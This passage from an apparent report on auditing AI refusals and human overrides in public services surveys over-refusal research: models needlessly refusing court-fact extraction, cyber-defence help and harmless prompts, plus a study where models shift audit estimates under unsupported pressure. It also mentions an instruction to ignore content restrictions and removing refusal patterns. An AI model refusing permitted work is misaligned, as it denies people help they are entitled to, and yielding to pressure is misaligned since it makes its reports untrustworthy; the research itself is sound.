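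*OR-Bench* (2024) counts a refusal as needless when a safe and plausible answer was possible. For example, a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for should get an answer. The benchmark has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are not, about 1,000 especially difficult ones and 600 that are toxic. Cui et al. (2025) used it to test 32 models from eight families. The project's website plots each model's refusal rate on toxic prompts against its rate on seemingly toxic ones, so a model gains nothing by refusing more of everything.

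Both benchmarks concentrate on requests that sound alarming. They can show whether a model separates the harmful ones from the harmless ones, but neither was designed to measure how many plainly worded harmful requests a model fails to refuse. That failure is the more likely one in a service like New York's MyCity chatbot, where landlords and employers asked ordinary questions and would break the law if they acted on a wrong answer.

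*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that models refuse harmless requests because the harmful requests used in safety training also contain harmless material, such as an ordinary event or a phrase that asks for help, and a model can learn to refuse that material too. The researchers took harmless requests that models had learned to refuse and reworded them in three steps, each less similar to the training examples. One of the requests asked how to get documents from an office filing cabinet "legally and securely". The models refused less often as the similarity fell.

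### Evidence from controlled tests

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used the full two-by-two design. A small Qwen model refused 100% of harmful requests in either wording, 59% of harmless requests that sounded alarming and 8% of harmless requests that sounded plain. The same calculation as above gives a harm effect of 66.5 points and a surface effect of 25.5. Alarming wording could not have raised the refusal rate for harmful requests, because the model already refused all the plainly worded ones.

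A second model refused less often, which makes its results more informative. It refused 66% of harmful requests in alarming wording, 59% of harmful requests in plain wording and only 12% of harmless requests in alarming wording. If refusals had followed wording alone, the model would have refused the harmless requests in alarming wording more often than the harmful ones in plain wording. This is good evidence that refusals can follow harm, although the model failed to refuse at least a third of the harmful requests in either wording.

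The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also suggests that refusals follow harm more than surface features. Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and its developers tested it on four levels of harm. In the two middle levels, which they call gray areas, appearances are a poor guide because the harmful requests have ambiguous intent or an apparently beneficial purpose. Beam complied with 70.8% of the harmless gray-area requests and refused or redirected 83.4% of the harmful ones. The developers ran this test themselves and did not match the harmful and harmless requests word for word, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

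Sentence form affects refusals, as does vocabulary. In *Mood Matters* (2026), the model refused harmful requests most often when they were phrased as commands (100%) or statements (98%), but it also refused harmless requests most often in those forms (25% and 30%). When the researchers suppressed the model's response to sentence form, it complied with harmful requests in only 8% of cases. They conclude that a separate signal of harm can sustain a refusal without the grammatical cue.

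Surface effects were larger in other experiments. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that one model answered about 2% of a set of harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and just over half when they were worded indirectly. Removing alarming words, as in the two-by-two experiment, may therefore be a milder test than making the whole request less direct.

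Single words can also change whether a model refuses. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight models on harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse. Replacing one content word with a synonym that had no harmful association lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. They then added one alarming but unrelated word to 130 harmful requests that all eight models had answered, and refusal rose by 10 to 49 points. The models were right to refuse these requests but did so for the wrong reason, and an ordinary test would have counted the refusals as successes.

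The influential words differ between models. Zhang and colleagues ranked the words by their effect on each model and compared seven of these rankings with the eighth. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. A department that changes its model therefore can't rely on its old list of influential words.

These experiments suggest that harm usually affects refusals more than wording does, but that wording can still determine whether a model refuses in many individual cases. They mostly used general-purpose harmful requests. Nobody appears to have published an experiment with the same design on wrongful benefit suspensions or unlawful housing advice, where the person at risk is often someone other than the user.

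### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

The requests in two cells of a table may differ in ways the auditor did not intend; for example, the harmful ones may be longer. A matched-pair test reduces this risk by using two versions of each case that differ in only one way. If that difference does not affect harm, the system should make the same decision on both versions.

For example, an auditor asks an assistant 200 legitimate questions in English and then in Polish. The results, again invented, are as follows.

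| | Refuses in Polish | Answers in Polish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in English | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Answers in English | 24 | 150 | 174 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The assistant refuses 22% of the questions in Polish and 13% in English. McNemar's test determines whether chance could easily explain the difference. It ignores the 170 questions with the same outcome in both languages and looks only at the 30 with different outcomes. If language had no effect, each of the 30 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The probability of 24 or more going against Polish would be

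*P* = [C(30,24) + C(30,25) + … + C(30,30)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0007,

where C(30,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from 30. An auditor who would also have reported a difference in the other direction should double this, to 0.0014. With five or fewer differing pairs, the doubled figure can't fall below 0.05 even if they all go the same way, so a small test that finds "no significant difference" may simply have been too small.

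An auditor who tests many languages and personal attributes will find some differences by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this. With 20 tests, the smallest *P* value must be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the next smallest below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The auditor should also repeat some questions to measure how much the answers vary when the question stays the same.

An assistant that never refuses would pass every test of this kind. The auditor therefore also needs pairs in which one fact changes the harm, so the decision should change too. For example, the request for evidence reached the claimant in one version of a file but went to her old address in the other.

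Such pairs are hard to write. *Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests models that can carry out tasks with software, pairs a request to pay an authorised invoice with a request to pay a bribe. According to its documentation, the two differ in more than their ethics. The pairs still help detect excessive caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 harmless tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 61. Neither took a harmful action in its paired requests, so the harmful requests alone would not have shown this difference between the models.

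*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a useful safeguard for writing pairs. As the researchers wrote harmless twins for harmful requests, software counted how often each word appeared in only one request of a pair. If a word keeps appearing only in the harmful requests, a system can identify them by that word alone, so the writers checked their work against a running list of such words. Even so, the median pair differed by seven words, and a check raised doubts about the label of at least one request in about 5% of pairs. In the benefits example, the same count would quickly show that "hospital" appeared only in the wrongful drafts.

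### Addresses, nationalities and languages in scoring tools

Matched pairs also work for software that scores people. The auditor copies a claimant's record, changes her address or nationality, keeps every fact that bears on harm, and runs both versions. The auditor should compare the scores as well as the final decisions, because a two-point change rarely moves any one claim across the threshold, but in a large caseload it will affect everyone close to that threshold.

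Changing one field may not be enough to test whether a tool treats foreign nationals differently. A tool that never receives a claimant's nationality may still receive her interpreter's language, her type of identity document and the number of years her records cover, so the auditor would have to change these together. The new record must also be plausible. If it combines a Glasgow address with a landlord in Cornwall, the tool may be responding more to the mismatch than to the address.

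DWP found that the advances model over-referred non-UK nationals, but it compared whole groups, so the finding doesn't show which inputs raised their scores. Matched pairs could help trace the cause. The group comparison would still be needed, because it also detects unequal results that arise from a combination of ordinary-looking inputs.

Sometimes a surface feature is relevant to the decision. An address can determine how much rent a benefit will cover, and nationality may be relevant to immigration status, which can affect entitlement. Language can matter because a claimant who did not answer a letter she could not read has had no fair chance to reply, so a refusal step should be more likely to block the suspension of her benefit.

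The auditor can deal with this by stating the relevant fact in both versions. To test nationality, for example, the auditor can write in both records that the claimant's immigration status entitles her to the full benefit. If changing her nationality still alters the decision, differences in entitlement can't explain it. To test language, the auditor can write in both records that she received the letter in a language she reads.

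It is harder to tell whether refusals follow harm when the relevant fact is missing from the data. Suppose 12% of drafted suspensions are wrongful for people in temporary housing and 6% for everyone else, because more of their letters go astray. A system that refuses more drafts for people in temporary housing will stop more wrongful suspensions, so housing status is a useful feature. But the system will give no extra protection to someone in a permanent home whose letter also went astray. The department would do better to record whether each letter arrived. If housing status then stops affecting refusals, the system had been using it as a substitute for delivery.

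Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) found in *Silenced Biases* that refusals can hide a language model's unequal preferences by race or nationality, so a refusal does not show that the model treats groups equally.

### A role statement in Swiss court work

The most relevant matched-pair evidence for public bodies comes from a study of court work, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, October 2026). Courts often can't send confidential files to a commercial supplier, so some use small models on their own computers. Guides to such models commonly advise users to state their role, and the study tested whether doing so affects refusals.

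The researchers collected 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and split the factual sections into 1,652 paragraphs, each available in English, French and German. They asked four models to extract the key information from each paragraph, once with no introduction and once after a statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. They adapted this statement from prompts that a national supreme court uses. They set the models to give the most probable answer each time, which removes most random variation. They identified refusals using another language model and a list of refusal phrases.

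| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% → 69.0% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 25.6% → 28.5% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% → 3.9% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.8% → 2.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

Each entry gives the refusal rate without the role statement, then with it. In English, the statement caused Llama to refuse about 830 more paragraphs. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing. The increases for Llama and Apertus were statistically significant in all three languages (McNemar's test with Holm's correction). But the test treats the paragraphs as independent, and they come from only 200 judgments, about eight from each. That can't explain a 50-point rise, but it makes Llama's small increase in German less certain.

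Kucherenko and colleagues also tested 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. In English, the supreme-court statement raised the refusal rate from 7.3% to 13.2% for Llama, from 10.7% to 21.8% for Gemma and from 5.6% to 12.2% for Apertus. Saying the user was a defence lawyer raised it too. For Gemma and Apertus, both statements led to more refusals than an explicit instruction to ignore content restrictions.

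Results on the OR-Bench benchmark were a poor predictor of refusals on the real judgments. Gemma's refusals doubled on the benchmark but stayed close to zero on the judgments. Llama's refusals increased far more in German (from 16.5% to 53.3%) than in English on the benchmark, but more in English than in German on the judgments. The tasks also differed, since the models had to answer the benchmark prompts but summarise the facts of the judgments. A court would need to test models on its own documents, in each language it uses.

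The paper's summary of its results is sometimes too strong. It says legal roles raise refusal rates by a factor of 2 to 20, but the defence-lawyer statement raised Llama's rate in English from 7.2% to 11.1%, a factor of 1.5. The text says neither statement significantly affected Qwen, but the detailed results mark the lawyer statement's effect as significant. The researchers also conclude that exact phrasing matters little. In their check on 200 prompts, a paraphrase of the lawyer statement increased Apertus's refusals from 34 to 57, so phrasing changed the size of the effect but not its direction.

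The study has two main limits. All four models are small, with about eight billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may behave differently. The study also contains no harmful requests, so it covers only the bottom row of the two-by-two table. It therefore can't show whether the role statement makes the models more cautious about everything, including harmful requests, or only adds needless refusals. The study also lacks a control with an equally long statement about an unrelated job, such as gardening, which would show how much of the effect comes from legal authority.

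The role statement should have made no difference in these tasks, because extracting facts from a published judgment is harmless whoever asks. For other requests, the right response depends on who is asking. For example, a police officer may be entitled to a person's address when a member of the public is not. But anyone can type "I am a police officer", so a public body should verify the role through its login system and test whether the assistant responds to the verified role.

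### Authorised cyber defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in cybersecurity. It analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, but three language models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused most often when asked to help harden a system against attack (43.8%) or analyse malware (34.3%).

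Models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained one of 11 terms associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. The two groups of prompts covered different tasks, so vocabulary may not explain the whole gap. The percentages also imply that only about 5% of prompts contained a listed term and that these prompts accounted for about one in eight refusals, so most needless refusals had some other cause.

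Campbell and colleagues tested this by training software to predict refusals. Predictions based on the listed terms and statements of authorisation scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical summary of the whole prompt scored 0.83. The models seem to have responded to a general resemblance to harmful requests, most of which a list of forbidden words would miss.

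Models refused 21.8% of prompts that said the work was authorised, for example with "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), but only 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. When a language model rewrote the first group to remove the statements, refusal fell to 13.7%. This second comparison is closer to a matched-pair test, although the published example shows that the rewriting also changed other words. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts with both an attack term and a statement of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of these.

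Phrase matching also exaggerated the refusal rates. In a sample of 200 responses, it found refusals in 50%, while human reviewers found them in 35%. The comparisons may still hold if the errors were similar across groups. Like the court study, this one included no harmful requests, so the results don't show whether claims of authorisation would also have led a model to help an attacker. *Which Words a Model Fears* provides some independent support for the main finding. It tested 24 words expected to reduce refusals, including words about authorisation and professional work, and no category of these words reduced them.

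Fraud investigators and child-protection workers are in a similar position to the defenders. To prevent harm, they have to write about forged documents or injuries to a child. A test for their department should therefore use the language of real casework, with and without the role statement the department plans to use.

These results can go out of date without warning. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the systems. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion. The suppliers had not announced either change. A department that rents a model should rerun its matched-pair tests on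 a schedule as well as after each announced update.

### Harm and refusal inside the model

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record if they have a copy of the model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared each model's activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the complete input, after the formatting markers that follow the instruction.

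At the first point, the activations grouped prompts mainly by whether they were harmful, and at the second, mainly by whether the model would refuse them. Harmless prompts that the models refused were therefore mostly grouped with other harmless prompts at first, then with refused ones. This suggests that the models distinguished these prompts from harmful ones before the refusal formed. Wording alone is unlikely to explain the first grouping, because many of these prompts came from *XSTest* and sounded alarming.

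*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested a Qwen model on harmful and harmless requests in both alarming and plain wording. The model's internal measure of harm was 0.98 for harmful requests in either wording, 0.23 for harmless requests in alarming wording, and 0.04 for harmless requests in plain wording. But the model refused 59% of the harmless requests in alarming wording, so its refusals responded more strongly to wording than its internal measure of harm did.

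Correct and needless refusals may also have different causes. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful requests shared one pattern of activation across tasks. Removing that pattern reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The patterns behind needless refusals varied between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. If other models work this way, a developer can't remove all needless refusals with one adjustment, and an auditor should test each task separately.

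Refusals may depend on a narrow representation of harm inside the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 42 matched pairs of requests that called for opposite moral judgements. The experiment copied part of the model's activations for one request into its processing of the other, then measured how far its moral judgement and its tendency to refuse shifted. In OLMo-3, copying more of the moral content shifted the judgement further, up to 66% of the full effect, but refusal levelled off at about 24%, close to the effect of a single signal for harm.

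A refusal mechanism that depends on such a narrow signal might not respond to a polite letter that suspends the wrong person's benefit, even if the same model would classify the suspension as unfair when asked. The evidence for this is still weak. With only 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal responded to moral content about as broadly as judgement did, and the result for Qwen was inconclusive.

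Researchers can also mistake surface for harm when they interpret activations. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested detectors that identify malicious requests from activations, and found that they relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. In one set-up, accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 18% and 37% after the researchers controlled for these patterns. Maskey and colleagues warn that the near-perfect accuracy of one of their own detectors may have the same cause. A court that runs an open model on its own computers could install such a detector, but should first test it on all four combinations of harm and surface.

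## Do officials reject the recommendations that would do harm?

If no rule or model stops a harmful recommendation, the official who receives it can still reject it. The law sometimes requires this check, but the check protects people only if officials reject harmful recommendations more often than sound ones.

### Two override rates

Staff in Allegheny County followed 61% of the automatic recommendations to investigate, so they overrode 39%. To find out whether they overrode the right ones, an auditor needs one override rate for wrong recommendations and another for right ones. The difference is the override gap:

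override gap = override rate when the recommendation is wrong − override rate when it is right.

For example, two benefits offices each receive 500 recommendations to suspend someone's benefit, and 100 of the 500 are wrongful. Staff in each office override 100 recommendations.

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful recommendations overridden | 68 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 32 of 400 | 80 of 400 |
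| Overall override rate | 20% | 20% |
| Override gap | 68% − 8% = 60 points | 20% − 20% = 0 points |

Both offices would report the same override rate. But the south office would have done as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override, and 80 of its claimants wrongly lost their benefit, compared with 32 in the north. A negative gap means that staff override sound recommendations more often than wrongful ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

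The auditor should publish both override rates as well as the gap. An office that overrides 95% of wrongful recommendations and 35% of sound ones also has a gap of 60 points, but it lets through only five wrongful suspensions and makes 140 needless refusals. This office does better than the north office if a wrongful suspension is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, but worse if it is only twice as bad.

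Even with the right answer for all 500 cases, the north office's gap has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. With 100 cases, 20 of them wrongful, the margin would be about 21 points. To get the right answers, independent reviewers have to re-examine random samples of both followed and overridden recommendations without seeing the official's decision.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

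Automation bias leads people to follow a tool's recommendation even when information available to them shows that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two forms of this error. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a caseworker suspends a benefit despite a hospital letter on file. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a call screener might dismiss a worrying report about a child because the family's score is low.

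The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Each tendency narrows the override gap, because automation bias leads officials to override fewer wrong recommendations and algorithm aversion leads them to override more right ones.

Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggests that complex tasks and time pressure increase reliance on a tool, while having to account for decisions to others reduces automation bias. Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the correct answer. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasts, such as whether a student will do well. Public services involve both kinds of task. A caseworker can check whether a claimant received a letter, but can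 only forecast whether a court will remove a child from home within two years. Findings about one kind of task may therefore not apply to the other.

Selective adherence means following recommendations that fit one's existing beliefs about a group and rejecting those that don't. An overall override gap can hide it. Suppose half of the north office's 100 wrongful recommendations concern foreign nationals. If staff override 44 of the 50 for British claimants and 24 of the 50 for foreign nationals, the total is still 68, but foreign nationals get much less protection.

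According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scoring tool more closely. Both patterns contributed to a wider racial gap in detention after the tool's introduction. The defendants may have differed in ways that the score did not capture, so unequal overrides do not prove that judges acted on stereotypes. They do give an auditor good reason to re-examine the cases.

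### Tests with planted errors

An auditor can measure the override gap using closed cases in which independent reviewers have established the right decision. The auditor attaches a wrong recommendation to some cases and a sound one to others, then mixes them into the officials' ordinary workload. Officials should know that such tests take place but not which cases are tests. Someone must intercept the decisions on test cases before they affect a real claimant.

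The test needs some errors that a careful official could detect from evidence on the file, and others that the official could detect only by asking for more evidence, for example by telephoning the claimant. Failing to override a recommendation suggests automation bias if the contradicting evidence was on the file, but if it wasn't, the failure may only show that the official had no time to make enquiries.

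If half the recommendations in a test are wrong, officials will soon become more suspicious than they are in their normal work. But if the auditor keeps the rate at a realistic 5%, a test with 100 planted errors requires 2,000 files. The auditor should also remove warnings from some cases that deserve one, because wrong recommendations to act only test whether officials follow bad advice, not whether they notice problems the system fails to flag.

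A comparison group that sees no recommendation shows how much harm the recommendation causes. Suppose 200 caseworkers each review a file in which the claimant should keep her benefit. Half see a recommendation to suspend it, and 30 of these 100 do so. Of the 100 who see no recommendation, 10 suspend it. The override rate is 70%, but the wrong recommendation still triples the number of wrongful suspensions.

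Showing staff false scores for real reports of child abuse would be unethical, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that staff may behave differently when they know a call is hypothetical. Accidental errors in live systems are therefore valuable evidence. When human mistakes affected Maryland's sentencing recommendations, judges tended to follow those that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. A planted-error test should include errors in both directions.

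### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline began using its risk tool in August 2016. For a time, a fault in the database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so the model could treat a family with a history of child-welfare contact as if it had none. As a result, some call screeners saw scores that were too high or too low, although most scores were correct or close to it.

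De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool's introduction. They excluded reports that the law required staff to investigate.

The tool influenced which reports staff chose to investigate. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but among reports that the recalculated score placed in the "mandatory" category, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%. Staff could still decide not to investigate a mandatory case if a supervisor approved.

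Staff overrode the tool by not investigating 34% of the reports that it displayed as mandatory to investigate, and 43% of the reports that should not have had this label. This nine-point difference understates how much more often staff overrode wrong labels than right ones, because the 34% covers both. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not give the override rate for right labels, but it can be calculated by assuming what share of labels were wrong. If a fifth were wrong, staff overrode about 32% of the right ones, a gap of 11 points. If half were wrong, they overrode 25% of the right ones, a gap of 18 points. On either assumption, staff did better than chance but still investigated 57% of the reports with a wrong label.

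Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. Reports that should have been marked for mandatory investigation were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the tool displayed, even when one component of the score was more than 12 points too low. When the displayed score was too high, the evidence that staff corrected for it was clear only in the highest range. The tool's errors were therefore less likely to leave children in undetected danger than the scores alone would suggest, but staff provided weaker protection against needless investigations.

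Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) call decisions like these "corrective overrides". Staff could make them without noticing a mistake in the score, though the term may suggest otherwise, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which contained the correct information. Their decisions could have matched the recalculated score better simply because both reflected the same facts. For a department that wants to keep this protection, access to the original records may matter more than training staff to spot faulty scores.

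In this study, a score is wrong if it differs from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what happened after social workers visited the families. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and for 15% of the others. This supports the staff's judgement, although opening a case is another official decision and does not prove that a child was in danger. There is no such check for the reports that staff did not investigate.

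All the staff in the study had learned to assess reports before the tool existed, so De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether new recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated better for the errors. This is reassuring about recent recruits, but it does not show what will happen when nobody in the office has ever worked without a score.

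The same study found that staff investigated Black and white children at different rates at most values of the risk score. It attributed the difference to other factors, including the software fault, to which Black and white children were not equally exposed. An auditor who compared override rates by race without knowing about the fault could have blamed the staff for an effect of the software.

### Trials and transcripts in child protection

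A randomised trial can show whether access to a score reduces harm. *Better Together?* reports a trial of 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care for a random half of households, and followed their usual procedure for the rest. Teams with access to the score consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

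The researchers measured harm through hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's decisions. Admissions with an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, a result that narrowly misses the usual 5% standard (*P* = 0.068). An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*P* = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six outcomes in advance but not the index, which makes this result somewhat less convincing. Later reports to the agency and removals from home did not change significantly.

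The improvement did not come from following the score. Teams investigated about 30% of children, and this share was almost the same at every score, with or without the tool. If the tool had recommended investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, teams would have overridden roughly 70% of those recommendations. An auditor who measured success by agreement with the score would have concluded that the tool was useless.

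Decisions that departed from the score also seem to have become safer. Among children with the maximum score whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it (*P* = 0.07 for the difference). Among children whom the agency investigated, its staff found injuries in 6% of cases without the tool and about 11% with it. Both results suggest that the teams got better at choosing which high-scoring children to investigate.

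Teams could have good reasons to disagree with a high score. The tool used records of past contact with the agency but not the new allegation, whereas teams heard the full report before they looked at the score. A family with a long history could have a high score even if the new report described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, such as those in which the team expressed uncertainty in its notes. The researchers suggest that a quick summary of the family's history left teams more time to think about what had changed.

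They also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it did no better alone than the teams did with access to it, although the difference was not statistically significant under realistic assumptions about the effect of an investigation. Using the algorithm alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams' decisions did.

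The trial provides less evidence about the harm of needless investigations, because hospital records do not capture the distress of a family under suspicion. Without the tool, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. Encouragingly, with the tool the rates were comparable. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

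In another trial, described in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) evaluated 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score made more foster-care placements and provided more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. Decisions moved towards the score in Northampton County but not in Colorado, yet both trials reported benefits, so how closely officials follow a score is a poor guide to whether it helps them. The two trials also used different outcomes, and a fall in reports could partly reflect who is watching a family rather than a fall in maltreatment.

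In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' conversations and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If this is typical, an error that moves a score from 9 to 12 may have little effect, while one that moves it from 12 to 19 could change what the team discusses. An auditor should plant errors of both sizes, because an auditor who plants only small ones might mistake indifference to the score for good judgement.

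### Judges and pretrial risk scores

American courts use risk scores to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on these tools and similar ones for sentencing and parole. They found that judges often override the tools, which have had at most a modest effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Evidence is limited on when overrides improve or worsen decisions.

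The tools are wrong often enough for overrides to be useful. The review reports results for six pretrial tools. Given a random defendant who goes on to reoffend or miss court and another who does not, the tools rank the pair correctly 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Judges can correct some of these errors using information the tool lacks, such as an expression of remorse. But they may also add new errors by responding to irrelevant cues, such as a defendant's demeanour, or because they are tired.

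Most judges may do worse than the score when they override it, while a minority do better. Suppose ten judges each override 100 recommendations. Nine of them are right in 45 cases and the tenth is right in 80. Overall, 48.5% of the overrides are right, so a court administrator might conclude that overrides are slightly harmful and restrict them. The restriction would prevent mistakes by the nine judges, but it would also stop the tenth from correcting the score's errors.

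The better judges are hard to identify. If a judge detains someone whom the score would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have offended. Judges with few overrides can also look skilled by chance. A judge whose overrides are no better than a coin toss has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, so about five in every 100 such judges would do so. A court should check a judge's apparent skill on new cases before giving that judge more discretion than others.

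### Caddy and its supervisors

Caddy is an AI assistant for advisers at Citizens Advice, a British charity that helps people with problems such as benefits, debt and housing. It drafts answers to advisers' questions, and a supervisor approves or rejects each draft. Unlike with GOV.UK Chat, an expert checks each answer before it reaches the person who needs help.

Supervisors passed 80% of the drafts without revision. This suggests that they found most drafts useful, but it does not show whether they rejected the right ones. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 drafts contain a harmful mistake and supervisors pass 800. With that same 80% approval rate, they could have stopped all 100 harmful drafts and 100 sound ones, or stopped 200 sound drafts and passed every harmful one. In the second case, one in eight approved drafts would be harmful.

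To distinguish these possibilities, Citizens Advice could re-review a random sample of drafts or plant errors in some, such as an answer saying that tax-free childcare has no £100,000 income limit. A fluent draft with one wrong figure would be a better test than an obviously poor one. Supervisors should also record why they reject a draft, because correcting a legal error is a much more valuable safeguard than changing the tone.

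### How abstention changes reactions to advice

When a system withholds some recommendations, officials may treat the rest differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested this in an online experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each time, they picked an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group received advice on all eight decisions. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions.

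The researchers then compared how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance by 15 points among people who rated their own financial skills highly. It lowered acceptance by five points among the others, though not significantly in the main analysis. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Self-rated skill predicted how people reacted to abstention, but their actual accuracy did not.

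Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of advice more than it increased acceptance. When their first choice was wrong, self-rated experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the experiment and 41% later. In the abstention group, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. Self-rated experts in this group also reported less mental effort. The researchers suggest that this explains the increase in acceptance, but they estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about two points of it, leaving most of it unexplained.

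The AI withheld advice at random, so the experiment shows how people react to abstention, not whether a refusal criterion works. All the advice it gave was correct, so the experiment doesn't show how abstention affects people's response to wrong advice. If caseworkers became more willing to accept both right and wrong recommendations, more wrongful suspensions would get through. The override gap might not change, because the override rates for right and wrong recommendations could fall by the same amount. A department that adds abstention to its software should therefore measure both rates before and after the change.

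The participants were members of the public who answered hypothetical questions for about 15 minutes. A caseworker who handles the same kind of claim every day may react differently. She may also find a reason such as "earnings data missing" more useful than a bare message that no advice is available because, unlike the participants, she could follow it up.

### When an official disputes a refusal

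An official can also disagree with a refusal. Suppose a language model declines to recommend suspending a claimant because the file does not show that she received the request for evidence. The caseworker replies that the refusal is too cautious and asks the model to reconsider, but gives no new information. If the model then recommends suspension, its initial refusal has not protected the claimant.

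*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) studied a similar situation in financial auditing. Language models played a member of an audit team and estimated figures in a fictional company's accounts. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. After the model gave its estimate, someone told it that the figure was too high or too low, without offering evidence. The experiment covered 12 model set-ups from four families and 9,050 of these follow-up messages.

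A challenge from the partner in charge of the audit shifted the average estimate significantly in nine of the 12 set-ups, compared with a neutral request to confirm it. Challenges from a colleague of equal rank and from a reviewer at another firm each did so in seven. The models were much more resistant to the company's finance director. When he pushed for a figure closer to the company's own, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never moved towards it. Claude Haiku 5.5 moved towards it in about a third of trials and Qwen in about a quarter.

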